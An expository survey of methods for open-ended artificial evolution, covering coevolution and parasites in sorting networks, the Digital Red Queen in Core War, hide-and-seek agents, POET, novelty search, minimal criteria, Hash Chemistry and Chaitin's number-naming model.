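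Barricelli had added a task for similar reasons decades earlier, writing that "we must give the genes some toy bricks to play with". Ashford and colleagues recount that when two of his number organisms competed for the same place, they played the game TacTix, and the winner reproduced. Their play improved over the generations. Opponents in a game can make the task harder as they improve, whereas a polynomial stays equally hard however well programs solve it.

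## Can competition between evolving rivals replace a fixed goal?

In coevolution, each population is part of the other's environment. *Dynamic Fitness Landscapes* (Bullock, 1994) gives the example of the peregrine falcon, whose speed could not have evolved if its prey had not become so good at escaping. A designer who wants something difficult normally has to reward easier versions first and raise the standard by hand, but rivals can raise it for each other.

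Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their evolving rivals. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguishes it from Richard Dawkins and John Krebs's stronger arms race hypothesis, in which adaptations add up over time. Modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than predators 50 million years ago were at catching theirs, but they might catch the prey of that time far more easily. A designer needs an arms race, because rivals can keep adapting to each other forever without getting better overall.

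### Sorting networks and their parasites

In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried coevolution on a practical problem, the design of sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to find a network that sorts every possible input in as few steps as possible.

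Suppose a sorting network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3. But it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then into 2, 1, 3. It sorts four of the six possible orders and fails only on 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1. A third step that compares positions 1 and 2 again would fix both failures.

Hillis worked with 16 numbers, a case that had already produced surprises. In 1962, Bose and Nelson conjectured that it required at least 65 steps.

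| Network for 16 numbers | Steps |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher; Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolved against random tests | 65 |
| Hillis, evolved against evolving tests | 61 |

In the first version, 65,536 networks were placed on a grid and mated with near neighbours. Each network's score was the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population produced the next generation. The runs soon stalled for two reasons. Once the population had a reasonable network, almost any change made it worse at first. Nearly every network also passed most of the tests, so those tests no longer distinguished better networks from worse ones.

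Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, the inputs that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. With a fixed score, the population tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but with parasites it was still changing after tens of thousands.

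The result was one step worse than Green's design, and Hillis had given evolution a large head start by building into every starting network the 32 steps that most of the best networks began with. Miconi adds that this problem has an outside standard, which most competitions lack. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts any input, so testing all 65,536 such sequences shows whether a 16-number network works, regardless of its rivals.

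### Cycling and disengagement

Coevolution can cycle. If B evolved to beat C, and A evolved to beat B, A may still lose to C, as in rock-paper-scissors. The population then returns to old strategies, even though each generation is better than the last at beating its current opponents.

Miconi argues that researchers have often confused several meanings of "better". New individuals may do better than their ancestors against their current opponents, against every opponent the run has produced so far, or against every possible opponent. Selection directly favours only success against current opponents, although designers usually want success against all possible ones. Miconi also found that simple strategies exploiting one weakness often displaced more sophisticated ones.

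Disengagement, the other well-known failure, happens when one side becomes so strong that its opponents always lose. If every sorting network passed every test, all the parasites would score zero and selection among them would be random, so the tests would stop getting harder.

A graded score helps prevent disengagement because a loser that comes closer to winning scores higher than one that fails completely. Miconi never saw disengagement with such scores when evolving simulated creatures to compete for a box and later to fight. Rewarding parasites most for beating some of their hosts instead of all of them can also help.

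The usual remedy for cycling is an archive of past champions, often called a Hall of Fame. New individuals have to compete against these champions as well as current rivals, so a strategy that beats only the latest champion scores poorly. When Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with an archive, the individuals were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals that had evolved without one.

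Miconi attributes this to the growing number of past champions in the archive. The tenth champion makes up a tenth of the archive when added, but the hundredth makes up only a hundredth, so the set of opponents changes less and less. Competing against an archive therefore gradually becomes close to pursuing a fixed goal.

### The Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied these problems in Core War, the game whose instructions Rasmussen and colleagues had used for their soup. Programs called warriors share a ring of 8,000 memory cells and take turns running one instruction at a time. A warrior can stop a rival by writing an invalid instruction where the rival is about to run it. It can also start extra threads, which run code separately, and it stays alive as long as one thread is running.

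A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, writes the warriors and modifies them, because random changes to such code mostly break it. The fitness of warrior i in a battle is

F(i) = sum over all time steps t of (N/T) × a(i, t) / A(t)

where N is the number of warriors, T is the number of time steps, a(i, t) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step t and 0 if it is dead, and A(t) is the number of warriors alive at that step. In other words, the survivors at each step divide N/T points equally.

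Suppose one warrior kills another 20,000 steps into an 80,000-step battle. While both are alive they share the points equally, so each earns 0.25. The survivor earns another 1.5 over the remaining 60,000 steps and finishes with 1.75. If both had survived to the end, each would have scored 1. A warrior gains by staying alive and by killing its rivals early. Even a loser gains by lasting longer, which makes disengagement less likely.

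This formula is more general than most hand-written scores because it doesn't specify how a warrior should survive. It would work for any programs that can kill one another in a shared memory. But selection is still explicit, since the simulator computes the score, and the score measures survival but not reproduction. It also can't show whether warriors are improving, because the scores in a battle add up to N, and so average 1, as long as at least one warrior is alive at every step.

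Kumar and colleagues therefore tested the warriors against programs written by people. They first used fixed targets, running 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human programs. Together, the resulting specialists defeated 89.1% of these programs and defeated or tied 96.3%. Warriors that the language model wrote without these iterations defeated 1.7% on average. But the average specialist alone defeated or tied only 27.9%, which suggests that most had learned to beat the one opponent they were evolved against.

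The Digital Red Queen replaces the fixed target with a growing list of opponents. It starts with one warrior, evolves a second to defeat it, then evolves a third to do well in a battle with both, and so on. Earlier champions stay unchanged. Kumar and colleagues started runs from 96 human-written programs and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. They measured generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that a warrior defeated or tied without training against them.

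Average generality rose over the rounds, however long the history was. One of the evolved warriors defeated 80% of the human programs and tied another 4%. This is better evidence of progress than victories over ancestors, because the human programs were not used to select the warriors. But they are only a sample of the possible opponents.

The archive also reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors in which each beat one of the others and lost to the third, and found 77% fewer when warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one.

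Awkwardly, separate runs became more alike in behaviour over the rounds, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human programs. *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the institutions involved, compares this convergence to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

This convergence is encouraging for anyone who wants a robust program, but less so for open-ended evolution. The warriors probably behave alike because the game has only one way to win and some strategies work against most opponents. The language doesn't require them to, since Core War programs can in principle run any computation. The measure may also exaggerate the convergence, because two warriors that beat almost everyone would have similar lists of scores even if they fought differently.

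The effect was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, extrapolating from the fitted trend. Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, but Kumar and colleagues partly expected this because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition.

The designers still made many of the important choices. They chose the game and the survival score, and they limited warriors to 100 instructions. They patched the simulator because programs written by the language model exploited oddities such as numbers that grew astronomically large. To keep the search varied, they sorted warriors into a grid by how many threads each started and how much memory it used, and kept the best one in each cell (a method called MAP-Elites). The search did significantly worse without the grid. But a warrior with a new strategy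 survives only if it outscores its cell's current holder or lands in an empty cell, so the choice of these two measures determines which kinds of variety the search preserves.

### Hide-and-seek

Competition can produce more visibly different behaviours when agents have more objects to use. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated 3D space with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make rewarded actions more likely, rather than by evolution, but each team's progress still changed the problem for the other.

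Each hider earned 1 point per time step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders responded after only 10 million more by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area.

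Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after that. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

With the fitness functions described earlier, exploiting an error in the physics usually ruined the result. Here, when one team exploited an error, the other team responded as it would to any other move. This works only if opponents can respond, so the designers had to deduct 10 points from agents that left the play area.

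The series of strategies also depended on the setup. Baker and colleagues report only six stages, and fewer appeared when they randomised the world less. Training failed to converge when they used much smaller batches of experience. When they tested the agents' skills on other tasks, such as navigation and construction, the agents did better than untrained ones on several, but not by a large margin.

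### Evolving the problems as well

Most competitions keep the same rules however skilled the players become. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of competition at Go will produce a system that writes poetry, and argue that the environment has to evolve too. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that try to cross them.

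It starts with flat ground and a walker whose neural network has random settings, and then repeats these steps:

1. Each walker trains on its own course. The program tries 512 random variations of the network and moves its settings towards those that score well.
2. Courses on which the walker scores at least 200 produce mutated copies, with changes such as wider gaps or higher stumps.
3. A new course joins the population only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, with preference for unusual courses.
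4. At intervals, the program tries every walker on the other courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

Up to 20 courses are active at once, and new ones replace the oldest. The limits of 50 and 300 prevent disengagement by keeping out courses that are too hard or too easy for the current walkers.

Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them directly, using the same training method. The best scores in five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while a course counts as solved at 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because falling reduced their score by 100 points.

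Wang and colleagues also built a sequence of courses leading step by step to each target and gave this method as much computation as POET had used. It often worked for the easier targets but failed for the harder ones. The comparison favours POET somewhat, since the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a goal chosen in advance.

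Without moving walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult category. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward on its knees, which was good enough there. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. When this walker returned to the flat course, it replaced the kneeling one and reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the old gait after the same amount of training.

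POET eventually stopped producing new kinds of courses because its designers had described courses by a few numbers, such as gap width and stump height, each with a maximum. *Enhanced POET* (2020) replaced these numbers with a small evolving network that draws the ground, much like the networks behind Picbreeder's images. It measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the walkers the run had produced so far, and that some walker later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations with the old description, but with the network it was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000. It rose slightly more slowly in the second half because harder courses needed more training.

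The new version also measures how unusual a course is without referring to gaps or stumps. It runs all the walkers on each course, ranks them by score, and treats two courses as different if the rankings differ. This took about 82% more computation than the hand-made measure, but it could work in almost any domain, unlike the Digital Red Queen's grid of threads and memory.

The designers still fixed the walker's body, which limits how wide a gap it can ever jump. They also rewarded it for moving forward on every course. Wang and colleagues suggested evolving the reward function along with the courses, but left that for future work.

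## Can novelty, or a bare minimum requirement, replace a goal?

POET generates its own obstacle courses, but it still rewards every walker for moving forward. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, has no such reward and favours candidates that behave unlike earlier ones. A minimal criterion involves even less judgment, because any candidate that passes a threshold may reproduce and gets no extra credit for exceeding it.

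### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, this was the robot's position when time ran out, so two robots that took different routes to the same corner counted as identical.

The program then measures how crowded the area around each behaviour is. The novelty of a candidate x is

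ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to x, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer also chooses. Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance between the robots' final positions. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, which stores behaviours whose novelty was above a threshold when they first appeared.

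Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) in a small room and the goal is at (0, 4). A wall just below the goal blocks the direct route, and the only gap is on the far right, at x = 4. Four robots finish their runs, and k is 2:

| Robot | Final position | Distance to goal | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | (1, 3) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| D | (3, 0) | 5.0 | 13.0 |

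A score for closeness would rank A first, although A is stuck against the wall. It would rank D last, although only D has headed for the side with the gap. A score for novelty would rank D first and A last.

If the archive's threshold is 10, only D enters it. Suppose another robot then finishes where D did, while A, B and C are still in the population. It scores only 6.5, because its nearest neighbour, D's archived behaviour, is at a distance of zero. A robot that goes on to (4, 3), just below the gap, scores 9.5. Robots score less for finishing where others already have, so the population spreads through the room until some robot happens to reach the goal. Selection is still explicit, since the simulator computes a score, but the score has no fixed target.

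The archive keeps the population from returning to behaviours as soon as it has abandoned them. It doesn't have to be large. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved their harder maze in all 40 runs.

### Mazes and walking

Scoring by closeness to the goal almost always failed in the harder maze. In the easier maze, both this method and novelty search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the goal-based score. Novelty search also produced smaller networks, with an average of 25 connections instead of 67.

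Mazes suit novelty search because the behaviour description and the task both concern where the robot ends up. In a harder second experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved networks to control a simulated robot with two legs and no torso, whose only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The goal-based score was the squared distance the robot covered in 15 seconds. For novelty search, they described behaviour by the robot's position at each second.

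| Average or best of 50 runs | Novelty search | Goal-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Best distance | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Average connections in the network | 88 | 273 |

Early robots fall over, and a score for distance favours those that fall furthest, as it did with Sims's towers. More than 40% of the goal-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling, but once those run out, a robot can do something new only by staying up for a while. Four in five novelty runs found a repeating gait.

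The average advantage was modest and the novelty runs varied widely, so the experiment doesn't show that novelty search reliably produces good walkers. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that it is "better". Novelty search doesn't encourage a population to refine a solution once it has one. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, whose work they cite, repeated the maze experiment with a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with the goal found more exact ones.

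### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods look for many different behaviours and a good example of each. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer divides the space of behaviours into cells and writes an ordinary fitness function. The program keeps the best candidate it has found so far in each cell.

In the small room, the cells might be 16 squares of floor and the score how little energy a robot used. The program picks a stored robot at random, mutates a copy, runs it and checks where it finishes. If that square is empty, the new robot takes it, however much energy it used. If the square is occupied, the robot that used less energy keeps it. An efficient robot in the dead end can't displace a wasteful one near the gap, because robots compete only within a square.

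This protects stepping stones that a single ranking would discard, and the Digital Red Queen used it to keep its warriors varied.

MAP-Elites still relies on a hand-written score, so as a universal criterion it has most of that score's defects. The designer must also choose the cells, and their number is usually fixed. Evolution stops once every cell holds a candidate that no mutant can beat.

### Who decides what counts as different?

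Novelty search needs no goal, but someone has to write the behaviour description, which Lehman and Stanley concede "must be fitted to the domain". Critics can fairly object that this only moves the designer's preconceptions from the goal to the description.

Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of description matters in the harder maze. Recording each robot's position 200 times instead of once, which lengthened the description from two numbers to 400, made no significant difference. They also made the description cruder by laying grids of 24 different sizes over the maze and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Most of these grids made no significant difference either. Only 4 of the 960 runs with grids failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials, and even the grid with just four squares was enough.

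Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs when it described each robot by its distance from the goal. A robot in a dead end and a robot well along the correct route can be equally far from the goal, so once the first had appeared, the search did not count the second as new.

These results answer part of the objection. A designer has a lot of freedom over how detailed the description is, as long as it distinguishes stepping stones from dead ends. Position is an obvious choice in a maze, but it is much harder to see what to record about a short piece of self-copying code so that its descendants' first useful sense organ would count as new.

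A stronger answer would be a way to describe behaviour that works in any domain. Lehman and Stanley mention Faustino Gomez's proposal for a universal measure of the distance between behaviours, based on algorithmic information theory. The improved version of POET comes close to a universal description by comparing courses according to how they rank the walkers. This ranking requires a population of agents that already have scores, so it wouldn't work for a soup of random programs. Novelty search is a general method, but every use of it so far has depended on a domain-specific choice.

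The recipe also has settings to tune. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence (2017)* tried six values of k between 5 and 30 on a series of mazes, then used 15 for three of them and 10 for the hardest. This was a small adjustment made before the main runs. Replacing the behaviour description partway through evolution from replicators to intelligent agents would be a much larger change, and a criterion that needed it would fail the no-retuning test.

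### Novelty can run out or turn into noise

Novelty search in a closed space eventually runs out of new behaviors to find. *BR-NS (2021)* compared two versions of it in an enclosed maze. Both ended up covering the whole space of final positions, and the novelty of the population fell as the run went on.

Enlarging the space, the obvious remedy, can make novelty search less effective, as Lehman and Stanley found when they removed two outer walls of the harder maze. Robots could then keep scoring as novel by wandering into the empty area in slightly different directions, without learning anything about walls. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The goal-based score did no better, with 2, so the result is not a reason to go back to goals. It does show that much of novelty search's success came from the walls, which left few ways to be new other than navigating well.

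Lehman and Stanley's main reply to the charge of aimlessness is that novelty search produces simple behaviours before complex ones. Their evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and gradually adds connections. Small networks can produce only simple behaviours, so once those are used up, anything new has to be more complicated. This is Gould's argument about the left wall, except that novelty search rewards moving away from what already exists instead of leaving it to chance.

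The argument makes it plausible that complexity will rise, but that complexity may not be interesting. A maze has unlimited positions if one measures finely enough, so a run could go on indefinitely producing robots that stop very close to where earlier ones did. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this "underwhelming", and they leave the difference between complexity and interesting complexity to future research.

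Hintze's system is an extreme example of the problem with relying on novelty, because the novelty it produces is endless but trivial. According to Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (2020), Hintze claimed that the system met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness. Zhu and Van Roy's objection that novelty does not require improvement also applies to novelty search.

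Keeping novelty from running out therefore conflicts with steering evolution toward useful abilities. In a small, tightly constrained space of possibilities, the easiest way to be new may be to acquire a useful ability, but the space fills up. A space large enough never to fill up usually contains far more trivial differences than useful ones.

### A threshold instead of a score

For open mazes, Lehman and Stanley (2010) added a minimal criterion to novelty search, so that a robot's novelty counted only if the robot stayed inside the maze. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) removed the novelty score and kept only the minimal criterion. They argue that life on Earth has such a criterion, which is that an organism must build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus.

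Selection still operates under a bare minimum requirement. If 60% of one type's offspring pass and only 30% of another's do, the first type multiplies twice as fast, just as in the replicator equation. But a creature that passes gains nothing by doing better than its neighbours, so an unusual new way of passing can survive even if it brings no advantage.

Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that they think any open-ended system must meet:

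1. Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting it. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of their bodies and behaviour must have no limit in principle.

They offer the conditions as necessary, leave open whether these are sufficient, and give no role to competition. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, lists five overlapping requirements and claims that the five are sufficient. Taylor's additions include the requirement that mutations often lead from one viable individual to another, and a continuing "drive", which depends on selection pressure from competition for limited resources, environmental conditions or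 something similar.

### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley built an artificial world, Chromaria, to test their conditions. Each creature is a small coloured image controlled by a neural network. It senses a 10-by-10-point patch of ground, moves around and gets one chance to plant itself. If its colours match the ground closely enough, it becomes a parent. Otherwise the program removes it. The 100 most recent successful planters take turns reproducing.

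To check whether a body matches the ground, the program sorts every point of the body and of the sensed ground into eight basic colours. It then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of the ground. Suppose a body is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 60% magenta, 20% blue and 20% white. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. Planting succeeds because the total is below 1.

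At first, creatures can plant only on the world's coloured border. But planted bodies stay in place, so each one changes the ground for later creatures. A lineage that evolves some black can provide a place for blacker descendants, which is how Chromaria meets the second condition.

Soros and Stanley removed that condition by making creatures invisible to one another. They ran the normal and altered worlds five times each from two ancestors, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread into new places and colours in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. The variance of the creatures' positions along their paths was about 2.5 to 3.4 times as large in the normal worlds. The result is clear but unsurprising, because creatures that can't see each other can match only the original border and background.

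Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the minimal criterion by varying how closely a creature's body had to match the ground. In one version, every creature had offspring whatever it did. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. They sorted bodies into 216 groups by colour and counted how many groups contained a parent at some point.

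| Required match | Runs | Colour groups reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 on average | Steady, orderly spread |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures lost the ability to plant, and the visible world stopped changing |

The last row supports the objection that a trivial threshold selects for nothing. Without a requirement to plant, mutations destroyed the planting behaviour, much as they would have broken up the unrewarded code in Avida, and many creatures just crashed into walls. With any of the three thresholds, the share of successful planters roughly doubled over a run.

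The threshold could apparently be very low and still work. On the 2014 scale, a required match of 75% means that the differences must add up to less than 2, but two sets of shares that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total. If the 2016 runs used the same scale, a creature could plant anywhere that had at least one colour in common with its body. It still had to last 25 time steps before planting and then ask to plant, and these modest requirements may have done more than the colour match to keep the population competent.

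Neither experiment tested whether creatures must choose their own interactions or whether their complexity must be unlimited. In *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) describes Chromaria experiments meant to validate the conditions and considers them the first systematic test of such a framework in an artificial world.

Each run used a fixed threshold, which is an advantage because it needed no retuning partway through. But researchers found the useful range by trying several values, and the range that works for coloured planters is no guide to the right threshold for anything else.

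### Mazes and solvers that qualify each other

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) describes two populations that evolve together, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer a robot. Each population sets the minimum requirement for reproduction in the other. According to Wang and colleagues, a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it.

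Suppose network P solves maze 1, and a mutated copy of the maze has an extra wall. If P also solves the copy, the copy qualifies. A mutant of P that solves the copy but fails in maze 1 qualifies too, although a fixed test on maze 1 would have eliminated it. A maze that no network can solve never enters the population, so the mazes can't become too hard for the networks. POET's score limits serve the same purpose.

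A single run produced a wide range of mazes and of routes through them, without a behaviour description or an archive. This removes the part of novelty search that depends most on the designer. The idea would also work for any two populations in which members of one can succeed or fail at members of the other, though the designer still has to define success.

An easy maze meets the minimum requirement as well as a hard one, and a network that can solve only the easiest maze may reproduce as often as one that can solve them all. Some mazes will become more complex just because they start out simple. A later version limits how many networks can qualify by solving the same maze, which favours networks that can solve mazes that fewer others have used. The limit keeps the population varied without comparing genotypes, but it brings back the competition that Soros and Stanley had left out.

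### Below the threshold and above it

A minimal criterion can't help a population in which no individual meets it yet. Soros and Stanley acknowledge that the first individual must already meet it and that finding one is a challenge in its own right. For Chromaria, they bred the starting bodies by hand and used novelty search to evolve a network that could plant. If the criterion is self-copying, the first success has to arise by chance, as in the program soups.

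A bare minimum requirement can keep evolution going as long as organisms keep creating new ways to meet it, but it does not favour the more capable organisms among those that do. Taylor similarly distinguishes drives that push a system towards complexity, such as arms races, from drives that produce only change. In Tierra, parasites and hosts kept creating new ways to get copied, yet the creatures shrank in several runs because a short program can meet the copying requirement as well as a long one, and usually sooner.

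## Can one formula score replicators of any size?

A selection rule based only on copying tends to favour short programs. A designer who wants more than short programs could look for a formula that scores any entity, from a single instruction to a colony of programs. Researchers have proposed several such formulas.

### Hash Chemistry

A hash function is standard software that turns data of any length into a number. The same data always gives the same number, but even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (Sayama, 2018) uses a hash function to score entities of any size in a simulated world called Hash Chemistry.

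In this world, particles of 1,000 types, numbered 1 to 1,000, drift around a square. The program repeatedly picks a random group of neighbouring particles, sorts their type numbers into a list, hashes the list and rescales the result to a score between 0 and 1. A group that scores 0.8 has a 20% chance of being deleted and an 80% chance of being copied, though the chance of copying is lower if the area is crowded. Occasionally a particle changes type.

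If evolution could choose only among single particles, it would soon find the best of the 1,000 types and stop. Groups offer far more possibilities, an expansion that Sayama calls a "cardinality leap". Because hash scores are spread like random numbers, the best score among n groups should be about n/(n + 1):

| Particles in the group | Possible groups | Likely best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
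| 2 | 500,500 | 0.999998 |
| 3 | 167 million | 0.999999994 |
| 4 | 42 billion | 0.99999999998 |

However good the current best group is, larger groups almost certainly include a better one, but each improvement takes longer to find. One new group in 1,000 beats a score of 0.999, and one in 100,000 beats 0.99999, so each extra nine takes about ten times as many attempts. Earlier success doesn't help, because a mutant of an excellent group is no more likely to be excellent than any other group. This is the situation in the no-free-lunch theorem, where scores are scattered over the candidates at random.

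In *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, Sayama (2024) removed the square space and let up to 10,000 groups compete in random pairs. Over 100 runs, scores reached about 0.999 by step 50 and then rose slowly. A curve fitted to the largest group sizes gives about one particle at step 100 and six at step 2,000. Each tenfold increase in time adds fewer than four particles, so if the trend held, a group of 50 particles would take nearly two quadrillion steps to appear.

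The runs also stalled for long periods while a single type of group dominated. This is unsurprising, because the program mutates 1% of the groups at each step, which is at most 100 new groups. Once a group scores 0.99999, a better one takes at least 1,000 steps to appear on average, or half the length of a run.

In practice the score also has a ceiling. Sayama allowed 100,000 possible scores in the first model and 100 million in the second, to show finer differences near the top. Even with 100 million, one or two groups of three particles should already have the highest possible score. Runs of 2,000 steps test too few groups to find them, but a longer run would eventually need a designer to make the scale finer, which counts as retuning.

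To test whether selection caused the growth, Sayama replaced the original model's hash function with a new random number at every evaluation. All 100 populations died out. When the random numbers were high enough on average for the population to survive, the average group size levelled off instead of growing, but about three times as many new kinds of group appeared as with the hash function. Growth in size therefore depended on consistent scores, but the continual appearance of new kinds did not depend on selection.

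### Clusters on a grid

In *Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry*, Sayama (2024) moved the replicators to a grid, where they can obstruct one another. Any cluster of touching filled cells counts as one replicator. The program picks two filled cells at random and scores each one's cluster by hashing its shape and contents. It then copies the higher-scoring cluster over the middle of the other, with occasional errors.

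The highest score improves over time, but the average score rises and then falls. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) attribute the fall to crowding. A copy can partly overwrite a neighbouring cluster, leaving a different pattern with an unrelated score. They stress that the hash score is not biological fitness, because a cluster's number of offspring also depends on its surroundings.

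They then limited contests to clusters within a certain distance of each other. They also replaced some of the separate scores with a pairwise test, in which the program hashes both clusters together to decide the winner. The pairwise test allows cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors.

Horiguchi and Sayama tried 60 combinations of the two settings on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 30 runs each. Limiting the distance produced larger clusters, especially at about 70% of the grid's width. Using the pairwise test in about 40% of contests produced the most kinds of cluster. Using it in every contest kept the clusters small, and no type became dominant. Some disruption evidently helps, provided that a good cluster still wins most of the time. However, Horiguchi and Sayama found the useful range by trying many values, as Soros, Cheney and Stanley did with thresholds in Chromaria.

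In longer runs on larger grids with the original contests, typical clusters had only two or three cells on grids up to 300 cells wide. They grew little over 20,000 steps, although new patterns kept appearing. This weakens the earlier claim that complexity in the grid model grows without bound, though the new simulator uses a different hash function. In 50 to 70% of runs on grids 320 to 400 cells wide, clusters grew out of control and one giant cluster filled about 65% of the grid.

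The giants succeed because the program chooses contestants by picking cells, so a cluster with more cells enters more contests. If the grid has 10,000 filled cells, a cluster of three takes part in about 0.06% of contests and a cluster of 1,000 in 19%. A giant also loses little to a tiny winner, which overwrites only a small patch in its middle.

The edge of the grid limits this process in small worlds, because the program cuts off any part of a copy that would extend past the edge. Horiguchi and Sayama removed the edge by joining opposite sides of the grid. Giants then appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on a grid only 200 cells wide.

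On the grids with runaway growth, average size and average score tended to move in opposite directions, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.88, so growth in size clearly isn't growth in ability here. Horiguchi and Sayama compare the giant replicators to organisms that monopolise resources, and leave open whether this captures anything essential about the major transitions.

Even in the version without space, where growth did come with higher scores, a group of six particles can't do anything that a single particle can't. The score has no connection with behaviour. Hash Chemistry shows that a general score is easy to write if it doesn't have to measure anything useful. Sayama intended the hash function only as a stand-in and called for more meaningful evaluators.

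### Naming ever larger numbers

Gregory Chaitin proposed a score that depends on what a program does. In the main model of *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010), an organism is a program that computes a whole number and stops, and programs that compute larger numbers are fitter. There is only one organism at a time, and a mutant replaces it if the mutant's number is larger.

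This goal can't run out, because adding one to any number gives a larger one. Adding one forever would be as dull as making strings longer, but much better methods exist. Doubling 2 four times gives 32. Starting again from 2 and replacing each number n with 2 to the power n four times gives 4, then 16, then 65,536, then a number with 19,729 digits. Treating that whole process as a single step and repeating it gives numbers too large to write down in any ordinary way.

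The Busy Beaver function, BB(N), is the largest number that any program of at most N bits can compute before stopping. According to *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024), Tibor Radó proved in 1962 that it grows faster than every function a computer can calculate. Any fixed procedure for producing large numbers therefore eventually falls behind BB(N), and Chaitin says the task of producing them requires unlimited mathematical creativity.

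Chaitin then calculated how many mutations evolution would have to try before its program reached roughly BB(N). The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors:

| Method | Mutations tried | For N = 20 | For N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search that starts afresh each time | 2^N | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |
| Random mutations that build on earlier ones | about N² | 400 | 1,600 |
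| Mutations that Chaitin picks in the best order | N | 20 | 40 |

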